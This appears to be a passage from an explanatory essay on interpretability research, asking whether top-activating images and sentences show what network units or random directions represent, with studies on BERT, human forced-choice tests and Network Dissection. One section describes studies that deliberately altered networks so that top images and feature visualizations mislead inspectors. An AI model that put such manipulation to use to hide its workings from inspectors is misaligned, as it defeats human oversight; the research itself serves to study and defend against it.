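The researchers warn that a neuron can do well at this task without representing the concept, and choosing the best of many thousands of neurons makes good scores more likely. Still, this result is the reverse of the one for the monarch unit, where the top images fit a concept almost perfectly and the rest of the range fits it poorly.

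### Networks altered to change their top images

If the top of a channel's activation range reveals little about the rest, it should be possible to change the top and mostly keep the rest. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. They retrained AlexNet to change the top images of every channel in a layer while keeping the network's classifications as close as possible to the original ones.

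After the researchers retrained AlexNet, new images almost completely replaced the old top five in the channels they show from the last convolutional layer. One channel's top images changed from mosques and teapots to binoculars and tripods. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The top images also changed in content on photographs that the researchers had not used for retraining, so the network had not simply memorised a few pictures to avoid.

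In another version, they made goldfish photographs appear among the top images of many unrelated channels. Someone relying on top images would have concluded that much of the layer was devoted to goldfish.

Nanfack and colleagues also measured how much each channel's whole ranking changed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the last convolutional layer, it averaged 0.53 after retraining to remove the old top images, so about three-quarters of all pairs of images were still in the same order. Retraining without trying to change the top images gave 0.97. So the channels did change, and a few lost their old ranking almost entirely. But in many channels, the caption changed completely while much of the ranking survived.

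Another common way to interpret a unit is to create a feature visualization, a synthetic picture made by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. In the altered AlexNet, these pictures stayed largely the same even when the top photographs were completely different. For one channel, the synthetic picture still suggested cats, although most of the top photographs were now goldfish. Both methods use images that activate a unit very strongly, but here they led to different interpretations of the same unit.

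Synthetic pictures are no more reliable, however. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) added a small circuit that made an image classifier's units respond one way to photographs and another way to synthetic pictures. This let them make the visualizations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while the classifier's accuracy on photographs went from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy.

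In both studies, researchers changed the network on purpose, so the results show what is possible. Good performance does not guarantee informative top images, which matters if a company might want to hide something from an inspector. The studies do not show whether ordinary training produces units with misleading top images, or how often. There is no reason to think anyone tampered with the networks Szegedy and colleagues used.

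Geirhos and colleagues found a problem with synthetic pictures in an unaltered network. In each layer, they compared the activations from a class's synthetic picture with those from photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic picture was about as similar to those photographs as a photograph of a completely different class was. The similarity rose only in the later layers. Top-activating images are real photographs, so this finding does not apply to them.

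Their mathematical argument applies more widely. Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are. If we guess that every other input's activation is halfway between them, we will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about the unit, no method of guessing can guarantee a smaller error. For any method, some possible unit with the same extremes would make the guess wrong by at least half the range on some input. For example, one unit might respond strongly to every butterfly and another to a single photograph of a butterfly. If that photograph is the top image for both, we could not tell them apart from their extremes alone.

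The proof is about the worst case. Trained networks tend to give similar activations to similar images, so in practice we can infer something from the top image about images like it, and more from a list of ten. The proof also assumes that we have only the extremes, but researchers with a dataset usually have more. Szegedy and colleagues had to score every image in the set to find the top-activating ones, so they could have printed a second row of images from the middle of the range for each unit and random direction without running the network again.

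## What do raters find when they do not know where the examples came from?

Someone would still have to judge whether a row of images from the middle of the range had anything in common, and people differ in how readily they see a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the control that Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper lacked, using sentences and BERT. They also compared single neurons with random directions, but their raters did not know which sets contained top-activating examples and which were picked at random.

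### The blind comparison

The sentences came from four collections of text, or corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and QNLI, a dataset that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 coordinates as a neuron.

Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. There were three kinds of sets. The set for a neuron contained the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activations, and the set for a random direction contained the ten with the highest scores along it. The random-set control contained ten sentences drawn without regard to activation.

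| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 14% |

The researchers annotated the sets themselves and knew which corpus each set came from. This probably helped, because an annotator who knows that every Quora sentence is a question will not count "questions" as a pattern.

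The blinding wasn't perfect. Ten sentences on the same subject are unlikely to be a random draw, so an annotator could suspect that a coherent set wasn't random and may then have looked harder for a pattern. This could have widened the gap between the top-activating sets and the random ones. It matters less for comparing neurons with random directions, because annotators can't tell from a set's coherence which of the two produced it.

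### What the 14% baseline rules out

The speaker at the Carnegie Mellon reading group had asked how much meaning people would read into a random collection. For sentences, at least, people seem to read in some meaning, but not nearly enough to explain the patterns they find in the top-activating sets. With only 29 random sets, the true rate at which annotators find patterns in such sets could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. But even at 31%, they would find patterns in 20 or more of 25 sets less than once in a million tries.

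We can also estimate how many of the patterns came from the sentences. Suppose a share r of the sets has a real pattern that annotators always notice, and that they imagine one in 14% of the rest. The pass rate is then

r + 0.14(1 − r).

Setting this equal to the observed rates gives an r of about 77% for neurons and 79% for random directions, so imagination accounts for only a few percentage points in each case.

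The 14% is the rate at which both annotators found a pattern. A single viewer would find patterns more often, unless the two annotators always made the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each would see a pattern in about 37% of random sets, because 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.14.

The 2013 paper does not report how many people agreed on its captions. Even a single viewer who found patterns in 37% of random rows would find them in all eight rows less than once in 2,000 attempts. So imagination alone probably does not explain the captions for the eight random directions either, unless Szegedy and colleagues chose those rows from a much larger number or people find patterns in pictures far more easily than in sentences.

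However, the control cannot show why a set has a real pattern. Ten sentences may share a theme because the direction represents it, or because the sentences furthest along the direction happen to be neighbours in the embedding space, as in the model of ten digit classes. Random sentences are rarely neighbours, so they don't test the second possibility. A better control would use a random sentence and its nine nearest neighbours. If these sets also passed about 80% of the time, clustering could explain the high pass rates even if the directions represented nothing.

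### How close is the tie?

The two pass rates differ by about 2 points, in favour of random directions. This looks like a close match, but the groups are small and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the paper gives no confidence intervals. An approximate interval follows from the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 25 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 33) ≈ 0.104.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points, either way. The results are therefore compatible with random directions having a pass rate anywhere from 19 points lower than neurons to 22 points higher.

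How many sets would it take to find a moderate difference? Suppose neurons really pass 80% of the time and random directions 70%. With the usual convention of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 290 sets.

The table shows the same calculation for other differences, along with the chance that a study with 25 and 33 sets would detect them.

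| True rate for neurons | True rate for random directions | Sets needed per group | Chance of detection with 25 and 33 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 80% | 70% | 290 | 14% |
| 80% | 60% | 78 | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 36 | 72% |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 93% |

The study would probably have detected a difference if random directions had passed only half as often as neurons. It would usually have missed a gap of 10 percentage points in pass rate, and quite often a gap of 20.

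These figures assume that the sets are independent, which they may not be. The same few sentences can appear at the top of many rankings, as the Snoop Dogg question did. If two sets share several sentences, a pattern in one is likely to appear in the other, so 25 overlapping sets provide less information than 25 independent ones. The true interval is probably somewhat wider than 20 points each way.

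Annotators also varied in how many patterns they found, from an average of 0.56 per direction for one to 1.6 for another. If annotators who found more patterns happened to see more of the random-direction sets, this could hide a real advantage for neurons. Having each annotator rate as many neuron sets as random-direction sets would prevent this.

### One neuron, several meanings

A high pass rate would be more impressive if the patterns also held in other corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this by looking at the same neuron in different corpora. Their main example is neuron 221, whose top ten sentences suggested a clear description in each of three corpora, but the three descriptions were incompatible. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the description it suggested.

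Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so neuron 221 was not a rare exception. A neuron with one stable meaning would show the same pattern each time. If the 80% pass rate held in every corpus, a typical neuron would have a pattern in about three of the four, so most of those patterns must have differed from one another. This estimate is rough because one set can contain more than one pattern. The researchers report the same effect for directions that combine several neurons. They call it an interpretability illusion because a direction appears to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

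The paper traces the illusion partly to the corpora, which occupy separable regions of BERT's embedding space. Each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Moving along neuron 221's direction leads to different groups of sentences in the Quora and Wikipedia regions, so both descriptions of the neuron can be accurate for the sentences they were based on.

Those groups have themes because of local coherence, meaning that neighbouring sentences in the embedding space tend to be similar in meaning, as neighbouring images do in a trained classifier. The illusion persisted after the outlying sentences were removed, presumably because other groups of neighbours then lay furthest along each direction.

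The third proposed cause is the annotators' own tendency to find patterns. Given the 14% baseline, it affects the pass rates less than the other two do. It may affect the wording of a description more, since two people can agree that ten sentences have a pattern and still disagree about what it is.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains neuron 221 differently, attributing the conflicting results to "subtle polysemanticity". On this view, the neuron has several unrelated meanings, and each corpus contains strong examples of only one. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, because a direction that passes near several unrelated clusters is polysemantic, and the corpus determines which cluster supplies the top ten. But the geometric explanation has the advantage of predicting the result for random directions without further assumptions, since they pass near clusters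 too.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) agrees that the choice of dataset matters but argues that the illusion also comes from the unreliable practice of looking only at highly activating inputs. The monarch unit in AlexNet supports this, since its top images were misleading even within a single dataset. A better dataset would therefore not fully remove the illusion.

### Would a mixed dataset help?

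An obvious response is to rank sentences from many sources together. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies partly on this in its study of next-token neurons, each of which makes the model more likely to predict one particular word or word fragment next. It argues that these neurons are less prone to the illusion because they should do the same job in any context. Its examples also come from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and the top examples for each neuron studied come from at least two of them. A pattern that appears in both legal documents and computer code, for instance, is less likely to be an accident of one corpus.

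However, mixing the corpora does not guarantee mixed top examples. Suppose two corpora have 10,000 sentences each, and their scores along a direction are normally distributed with the same spread. If the average score is one standard deviation higher in one corpus, that corpus supplies about 9.8 of the combined top ten on average. The other corpus would usually not appear at all, even though it makes up half the data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* acknowledges a version of this problem, in which the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in specific contexts.

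Looking at the top examples from each corpus separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, is a stricter test than pooling the corpora, because a description that fits the top examples from all four is much harder to explain by the position of one cluster.

### Do descriptions of image units depend on the dataset?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence for image networks in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each unit was labelled with the concept that best matched where in an image it responded. They labelled the units once using ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once using Pascal (10,103).

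Sixty of the 123 units received very different labels from the two datasets. Unit 239 received the label "pool table" from ADE20k and "horse" from Pascal. Another unit changed from "tent" to "bus", and a third from "washer" to "bicycle". Many of the rest received similar labels, such as "plant" from ADE20k and "potted-plant" from Pascal.

Few of the label changes seem to come from polysemantic units, as unit 239 would be if it responded to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below 0.04, the standard threshold for assigning a label.

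Part of the difference could come from how common each concept is. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, so a unit that responds weakly to dogs and many other things is more likely to be labelled "dog" with Pascal. Also, a program assigned the labels, not people looking at rows of images. The researchers did not label random directions, so their result shows that descriptions of image units can change with the dataset, but not whether descriptions of random directions change more.

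A second experiment in the same paper reverses the procedure. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector in activation space to identify the concept in ADE20k and another to identify it in Pascal. The vectors identified their concepts fairly well in their own datasets, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This shows that a direction can work well in one dataset without being the only good one, or the best one elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the network lacks a single direction for "dog" or "ceiling", because several quite different directions can separate the same two groups of images in a space with many dimensions.

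They advise using a dataset similar to the one the network was trained on. Szegedy and colleagues did this, so dataset dependence is a smaller problem for someone who only wants to know how their networks respond to images of that kind. But the broader claim that the space contains semantic information along almost any direction would be stronger if the captions still held for a different dataset.

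### How far the BERT result applies to image units

There is less reason to treat the coordinates of BERT's final embedding as a privileged basis than the units of an image classifier, because BERT does not apply a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. The final layer does rescale each coordinate by its own learned factor, which may slightly favour the coordinate axes, but this asymmetry is much smaller than the one ReLU creates by setting every negative value to zero.

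We would therefore expect BERT's coordinates and random directions to be about equally meaningful, or equally meaningless, even if this isn't true of image units and random directions. The similar results of 80% and 82% fit this expectation, but they don't show whether image units and random directions would also get similar results, or whether annotators would have noticed a difference in meaning if there had been one.

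The 82% figure carries over, at least in part, to the 2013 evidence. To judge that evidence, we need to know how often a direction without a stable meaning would produce a convincing row, and BERT's random directions give a rough estimate. If the same rate applied to images, four random directions without stable meanings would all produce convincing rows about 45% of the time, and eight would all do so about 20% of the time.

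Even if meaningful directions always passed, the eight captioned rows in the 2013 paper would be only about five times as likely if random directions were meaningful as if they were not. This assumes that Szegedy and colleagues did not select the rows. If they did, the evidence is weaker still. The rate may also be different for photographs, since images cluster strongly by class in a trained classifier's last layers.

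Some of BERT's random directions may have meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also report evidence that BERT has some meaningful global directions, along which examples of a concept become more common from any starting point, and a few random directions may happen to lie close to one of these. However, this is unlikely to explain most of the 82%, because the typical pattern did not hold when the corpus changed.

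Global directions would have been a useful fourth group in the blind comparison. If they had also passed about 80% of the time, it would be clear that the test cannot distinguish stable meanings from local ones. If they had passed every time, and annotators had agreed more closely on the descriptions, there would be more reason to trust top examples than the existing results provide.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

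Bolukbasi and colleagues called for a similar test on images. No published study seems to have asked people to rate top images from units, random directions and random sets without knowing which is which. The closest image study, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features*, scored directions by computer. Its human data covered only single units. The computer's choices matched people's fairly well in the network's earlier layers but less well in later ones. Its scores for mixed directions therefore rest on the assumption that people would judge those directions much as they judge units.

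Studies of newer language models have used human raters, but made different comparisons. Several examined the features of sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce a model's activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8.

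This suggests that human ratings can reveal a real difference between two kinds of direction. It also shows why a graded scale is useful, since two groups may have similar pass rates while one has much clearer patterns. Besides top examples, though, the rating page showed the crowdworkers how removing a feature changed the model's predictions, which may have helped them. The crowdworkers did not rate random directions, so we don't know whether those would have scored closer to the neurons or to the features.

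*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a more carefully blinded procedure. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. They saw the features in random order and, apart from one group that a software problem separated from the rest, did not know which autoencoder or layer had produced them. But the experiment compared two types of autoencoder, not neurons with random directions. The same procedure would work for the 2013 comparison and would bring the number of ratings much closer to the 290 per group needed to detect a 10-point difference.

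A related control replaces the trained language model with one that has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that automated scores for autoencoder features were similar for both kinds of model in many settings.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a random-set control for images, with human participants. In the standard task, participants see images that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The control replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These should reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should score close to the 50% expected from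 guessing.

Participants did better than that, choosing correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models. Colin and colleagues explain that people can use the weakly activating images, which remained in place, to work out what a unit does not respond to, and then choose the other image.

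The baseline also differed between the two networks by more than their original scores did. ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable, with 83% correct against 80%, but the other network scored higher relative to its baseline. The baselines for units and random directions could differ in the same way, so an image version of this task would need a separate control for each. In the BERT study, one baseline was enough for both because the random sets did not depend on a neuron or a direction.

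## Can viewers use the top images to predict new ones?

People readily see structure in random material. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns showed observers thousands of images of visual noise and told them that half contained a faint letter S. None did, but the observers often reported seeing one. When the researchers compared the images in which an observer had reported an S with the rest, they found that the noise in the reported images formed a blurry S on average. The observers had picked images that happened to resemble the letter a little, and they noticed the resemblance only because they were looking for it.

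Expectations also affect how people match pictures with descriptions. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), Loren and Jean Chapman gave students drawings of people, each paired with symptoms of the patient who had supposedly drawn it. The Chapmans had chosen the pairs so that drawings and symptoms were unrelated. The students still reported connections, largely the same ones that practising clinicians believed in, such as a link between suspiciousness and drawing unusual eyes.

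People who caption a row of top images expect to find a pattern, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators varied considerably in how often they found one. A caption can go wrong in three ways, and a control with random sets addresses only one of them.

The viewer may see a pattern that isn't there. A random-set control measures how often this happens.

The viewer may also notice a pattern that the images do share but that the unit doesn't respond to. Ten photographs of white dogs on grass fit the captions "white dogs", "dogs", "fur" and "something pale on a green background", but the unit may respond to only one of these things, or to none. Comparing the row with random images doesn't help the viewer choose between the captions.

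A viewer may name a pattern after seeing the images and then count the same images as evidence for it. Suppose a viewer would accept any of 20 captions, each of which fits 2% of random rows of images. If the captions fit independently, at least one will fit a random row 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% of the time. A caption chosen beforehand would fit only 2% of the time. A fair test of a caption therefore needs images that the viewer had not seen when choosing it.

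### Interpretations that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that research on interpreting neural networks relies too heavily on unchecked intuition. A vivid picture can make people feel that they understand a network even if it misrepresents the network. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting such pictures to taking a Rorschach test, because researchers may see in them whatever they already believed. They mainly recommend that researchers state a specific hypothesis and what result would disprove it.

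One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had replaced all of a network's trained parameters with random ones and found that many methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps looked convincing largely because they emphasized edges, which people also find important.

Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from a trained network and a random one, and concluded that the method revealed little about the trained network. In the 2013 experiment, Szegedy and colleagues also got similar rows of images from units and random directions, but they concluded that random directions were meaningful too. We can't tell from the similarity alone which interpretation is right.

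Leavitt and Morcos also show how to improve a hypothesis in steps. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", which is too vague for any result to refute, and end with a prediction about how a network's accuracy would change if researchers silenced particular neurons or directions. The table applies the same approach to a row of top images.

| Claim | Result that would show it to be false |
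|---|---|
| The unit is meaningful. | None in particular |
| The unit's top images have something in common. | A row that nobody can caption, which seems to be rare even for random directions |
| People who have seen the top images can tell which of two new images activates the unit more. | Accuracy no better than guessing |
| They can do this more accurately for units than for random directions in the same layer. | Equal or lower accuracy for units |

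The 2013 experiment tested the second claim, for units and for random directions. The last claim is the one that would tell them apart.

Leavitt and Morcos would probably want more than accurate predictions. They cite their own experiments, in which making units less class-selective during training did little harm to a network's accuracy and sometimes improved it. People could therefore predict a unit's activations very well even if the network hardly needed that unit.

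### The forced-choice test

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the third claim in the table. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that weakly activate it, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly.

The channels came from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The example images were either photographs or synthetic feature visualizations, but the two new images were always photographs. The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 channels, and the second had 23 participants and 80 channels. The margins are two standard errors.

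| Examples shown | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% ± 2 | 82% ± 4 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% ± 3 | 72% ± 4 |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% ± 4 | 64% ± 5 |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to chance (50%) when they saw no examples. The examples clearly helped, so participants were not just imagining the patterns they saw. Ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, were more useful than the synthetic pictures.

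The researchers also tested whether expertise or hand-picked channels explained the high scores. People with no experience of neural networks did about as well as experts. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers or earlier authors had picked as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones. This is mildly reassuring about the 2013 rows for units, since hand-picking may not have made much difference, but accuracy near 92% left little room for a difference to show.

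The test prevents viewers from choosing a caption and confirming it with the same images, but it only partly solves the problem of choosing between captions that all fit. If the two new photographs show a white dog and a lorry, a viewer who thinks the channel detects white dogs and one who thinks it detects fur will both choose the dog. Their choices could differ only for a pair such as a white dog and a brown bear.

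The new photographs also came from the extremes of each channel's activations. Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by activation, then took the strongly activating photograph from ranks 91 to 110, within the top 0.22%, and the weakly activating one from the lowest 20. An image at rank 100 is likely to resemble those at ranks 1 to 90 for the same reason that the top ten resemble each other.

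### How well could people do with a meaningless direction?

We can use the model of ten digit classes to get a rough answer. As before, the direction doesn't represent any feature, and the class means are spread as widely as the noise. The strongly activating new image comes from around rank 100, and the weakly activating one from the lowest 20.

The digit with the highest mean supplies about 58% of the images near rank 100. The digit with the lowest mean supplies about 74% of the lowest 20. Suppose a viewer notices only which digit is most common in each set of examples, and guesses if neither new image shows the expected digit. The viewer has to guess in 0.42 × 0.26 ≈ 11% of trials and gets half of those wrong, so the accuracy is

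1 − ½ × 0.42 × 0.26 ≈ 95%.

Near ties between digits would change this somewhat. The model also doesn't predict scores for photographs, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and less tidy clusters. But it shows that viewers could score above 90% on a direction that represents nothing, as long as the layer places similar images together. So the forced-choice test rules out imagined patterns much better than it rules out the selection effect.

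### What happens when the images are less extreme?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger version of the experiment online. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected about 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. For each unit and type of example image, 30 different people answered a question. With photographs as examples, viewers answered about 80% of questions correctly for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some were much larger or had been trained on far more images.

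For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same examples but used less extreme new photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Even the 99th percentile is a large change, because it falls at about rank 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million images in the ImageNet training set, whereas the strongly activating photograph in the original task ranked between 181 and 200.

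Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. With synthetic examples, it was close to chance by the 99th percentile. People who had seen the top images could therefore predict much less about the rest of the range, which fits what Gale and colleagues found for the monarch unit.

The units that were easiest to predict at extreme activations were not always the easiest at more moderate ones. So if either units or random directions are easier to predict at the highest activations, the same may not hold across the full range.

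Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit's activations had a separate peak at the top, the examples might show a different kind of behaviour from the new photographs. They found a single peak with a smooth tail and concluded that the top images and the less extreme ones probably reflect similar behaviour.

This inference is weaker than it seems. In the ten-digit model, the combined scores of all the images also form a single smooth peak, because the ten classes overlap. Yet the top images are mostly one digit, while those at the 85th percentile are a mixture of many. If the new images come from the 85th and 15th percentiles, the viewer in the model is right only about 70% of the time, down from 95%.

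So even a meaningless direction could produce high accuracy at the extremes and a sharp drop at less extreme activations. This doesn't show that the units in the experiment were meaningless. Accuracy would probably drop less for a unit that clearly detects one thing than for a random direction in the same layer, but testing this would require measuring both.

### Choosing between two versions of the same photograph

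Giving people two images with the same subject also makes the task harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, placed to keep the unit's activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

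In this version, noticing that the top images all show dogs doesn't help, because both copies show the same dog. Participants have to work out whether the unit responds to the face, the fur or something in the background. This task is closer to choosing between several captions that all fit.

The experiment used 18 units from GoogLeNet and 50 online participants for each type of example. Participants who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Those who saw nine strongly activating examples were right 66% or 67% of the time, whether the examples were photographs, synthetic pictures, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for one patch. The first two authors also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

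A simple rule that used no examples, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, was right about 63% of the time. People who saw the top images did only about 3 or 4 percentage points better than this rule, and 6 or 7 points better than people who guessed from the photograph alone.

The selection effect does not explain the whole difference between 92% and 67%. The square had a fixed size, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. In some pairs, the two activations were also fairly close, and people tended to do better when they were further apart. Still, the result suggests that people who can recognize the kind of photograph a unit responds to often don't know what in the photograph it responds to.

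### None of these experiments tested random directions

All three experiments used single units. Zimmermann and colleagues state in the 2023 paper that their approach assumes the network represents features with individual units. They say that people's better-than-chance performance gives this approach some support but does not exclude other ways of representing features. Borowski and colleagues suggested studying combinations of units in future work.

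High accuracy for units alone therefore doesn't settle the 2013 comparison between units and random directions. If people predicted correctly 90% of the time for units and 60% for random directions, units would have a large advantage. If both figures were 90%, that would support Szegedy and colleagues' claim about inspecting top images, though the selection effect could still explain the result.

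The missing experiment would not be very expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to detect differences of 10 percentage points between networks, and calculated that they would need about 86 units per network with 30 answers per unit. The same design with 86 units and 86 random directions from one network would need 5,160 answers. They put the cost of over 200,000 answers at about $25,000, so 5,160 would cost roughly $650. Including less extreme images would add to the cost, and so would the control that Colin and colleagues' study suggests is necessary.

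### Succeeding by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had looked for the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples and chosen the other one. If those examples and one of the new photographs all show corn, for instance, a viewer can choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects. Colin and colleagues, who used a control to measure how much this shortcut helps, regard it as a basic flaw in the forced-choice test.

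Elimination could be particularly helpful for random directions, because their lowest-scoring images should look as coherent, on average, as their highest-scoring ones. The images that score lowest along v score highest along −v, which is also a random direction. In the ten-digit model, a viewer who recognizes only the lowest-scoring digit is still right 0.74 + ½ × 0.26 = 87% of the time.

A unit's least-activating images may be much less coherent than a random direction's. After ReLU, many images can tie at an activation of zero, and nine of those images may have little in common. Random directions could then match or beat units in raw accuracy only because their weakly activating examples are more informative. Borowski and colleagues used activations from before ReLU, which makes ties at zero less likely.

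Colin and colleagues adjust for elimination by subtracting each network's control score, which is how ViT-B/32 comes out ahead of ResNet-50. But subtraction is not the only reasonable adjustment. A network with a higher baseline also has less room to improve on it. If s is the original score and b is the baseline, the share of the available improvement that people achieved is (s − b)/(1 − b):

- ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.58
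- ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.57

On this measure, the two networks are practically equal, so the evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50 is weak.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that don't involve choosing between two images. In both, participants see a synthetic visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps that show where in each photograph the response is strongest. To measure localizability, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a strong response. To measure semanticity, they write a short description of what the examples have in common.

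The researchers applied these tasks to features of sparse autoencoders, not to single units. They tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the networks were trained on labelled images, the DINO networks on unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

| Network | Localizability (0 to 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
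|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the last four networks, did better than all of them on both measures. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at predicting where those features would respond and agreed least about what the features represented. This is fairly direct evidence that a convincing set of top images can give people a false sense of understanding.

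The localizability score is meant to give every network the same chance level. It uses p, the percentile of the clicked pixel in the heatmap, and m, the percentile of the heatmap's average value. The score is 0.5 × p/m for clicks below the average and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) for clicks above it, so a click on a pixel with average activation scores 0.5. If m is 0.7, for example, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75.

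However, the average score of a random click depends on the heatmap. The click has probability m of landing where the response is below the heatmap's average, and clicks there score 0.25 on average. Clicks elsewhere score 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5m, which equals 0.5 only if m is 0.5. If the response is concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.8, and random clicking would score 0.35 on average. So chance levels can still differ between networks, although people can no longer succeed by eliminating one of two images.

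This bias works against concentrated features, yet the networks with the most concentrated features had the highest localizability scores (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six networks). So the bias is unlikely to explain that result, though six networks is a small sample.

The description task has a different weakness. One of its measures, plausibility, uses an image-and-text model to calculate how well a description matches crops from the feature's nine most strongly activating photographs. The participant appears to have seen these same photographs before writing the description, so a high plausibility score shows that the description fits the top images, as many captions already did in 2013. The clicking task is a better test because it uses a new photograph.

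Colin and colleagues tested only learned features, so their results for the two tasks don't cover random directions. A random direction adds together the responses of many units, which may be strong in different parts of an image, so its heatmaps would probably be more spread out than a unit's. If so, people might find it harder to point to the right place for a random direction than for a unit, even when their top images are equally easy to caption.

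## Do units still match random directions when interpretability is scored?

A computer can score a random direction as easily as a unit, so an interpretability score allows the comparison that the human studies left out. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for one layer of AlexNet in *Network Dissection*. When they replaced the layer's units with random directions, the layer matched 80% fewer concepts. Zhou and colleagues, largely the same team, later added several checks in a longer version of the paper.

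### How the score works

The score requires images in which people have already labelled what appears and where. Bau and colleagues merged five labelled datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, materials, textures, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

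A convolutional unit responds at every position in an image, so its output is a coarse grid of numbers, the activation map. The program scores a unit as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
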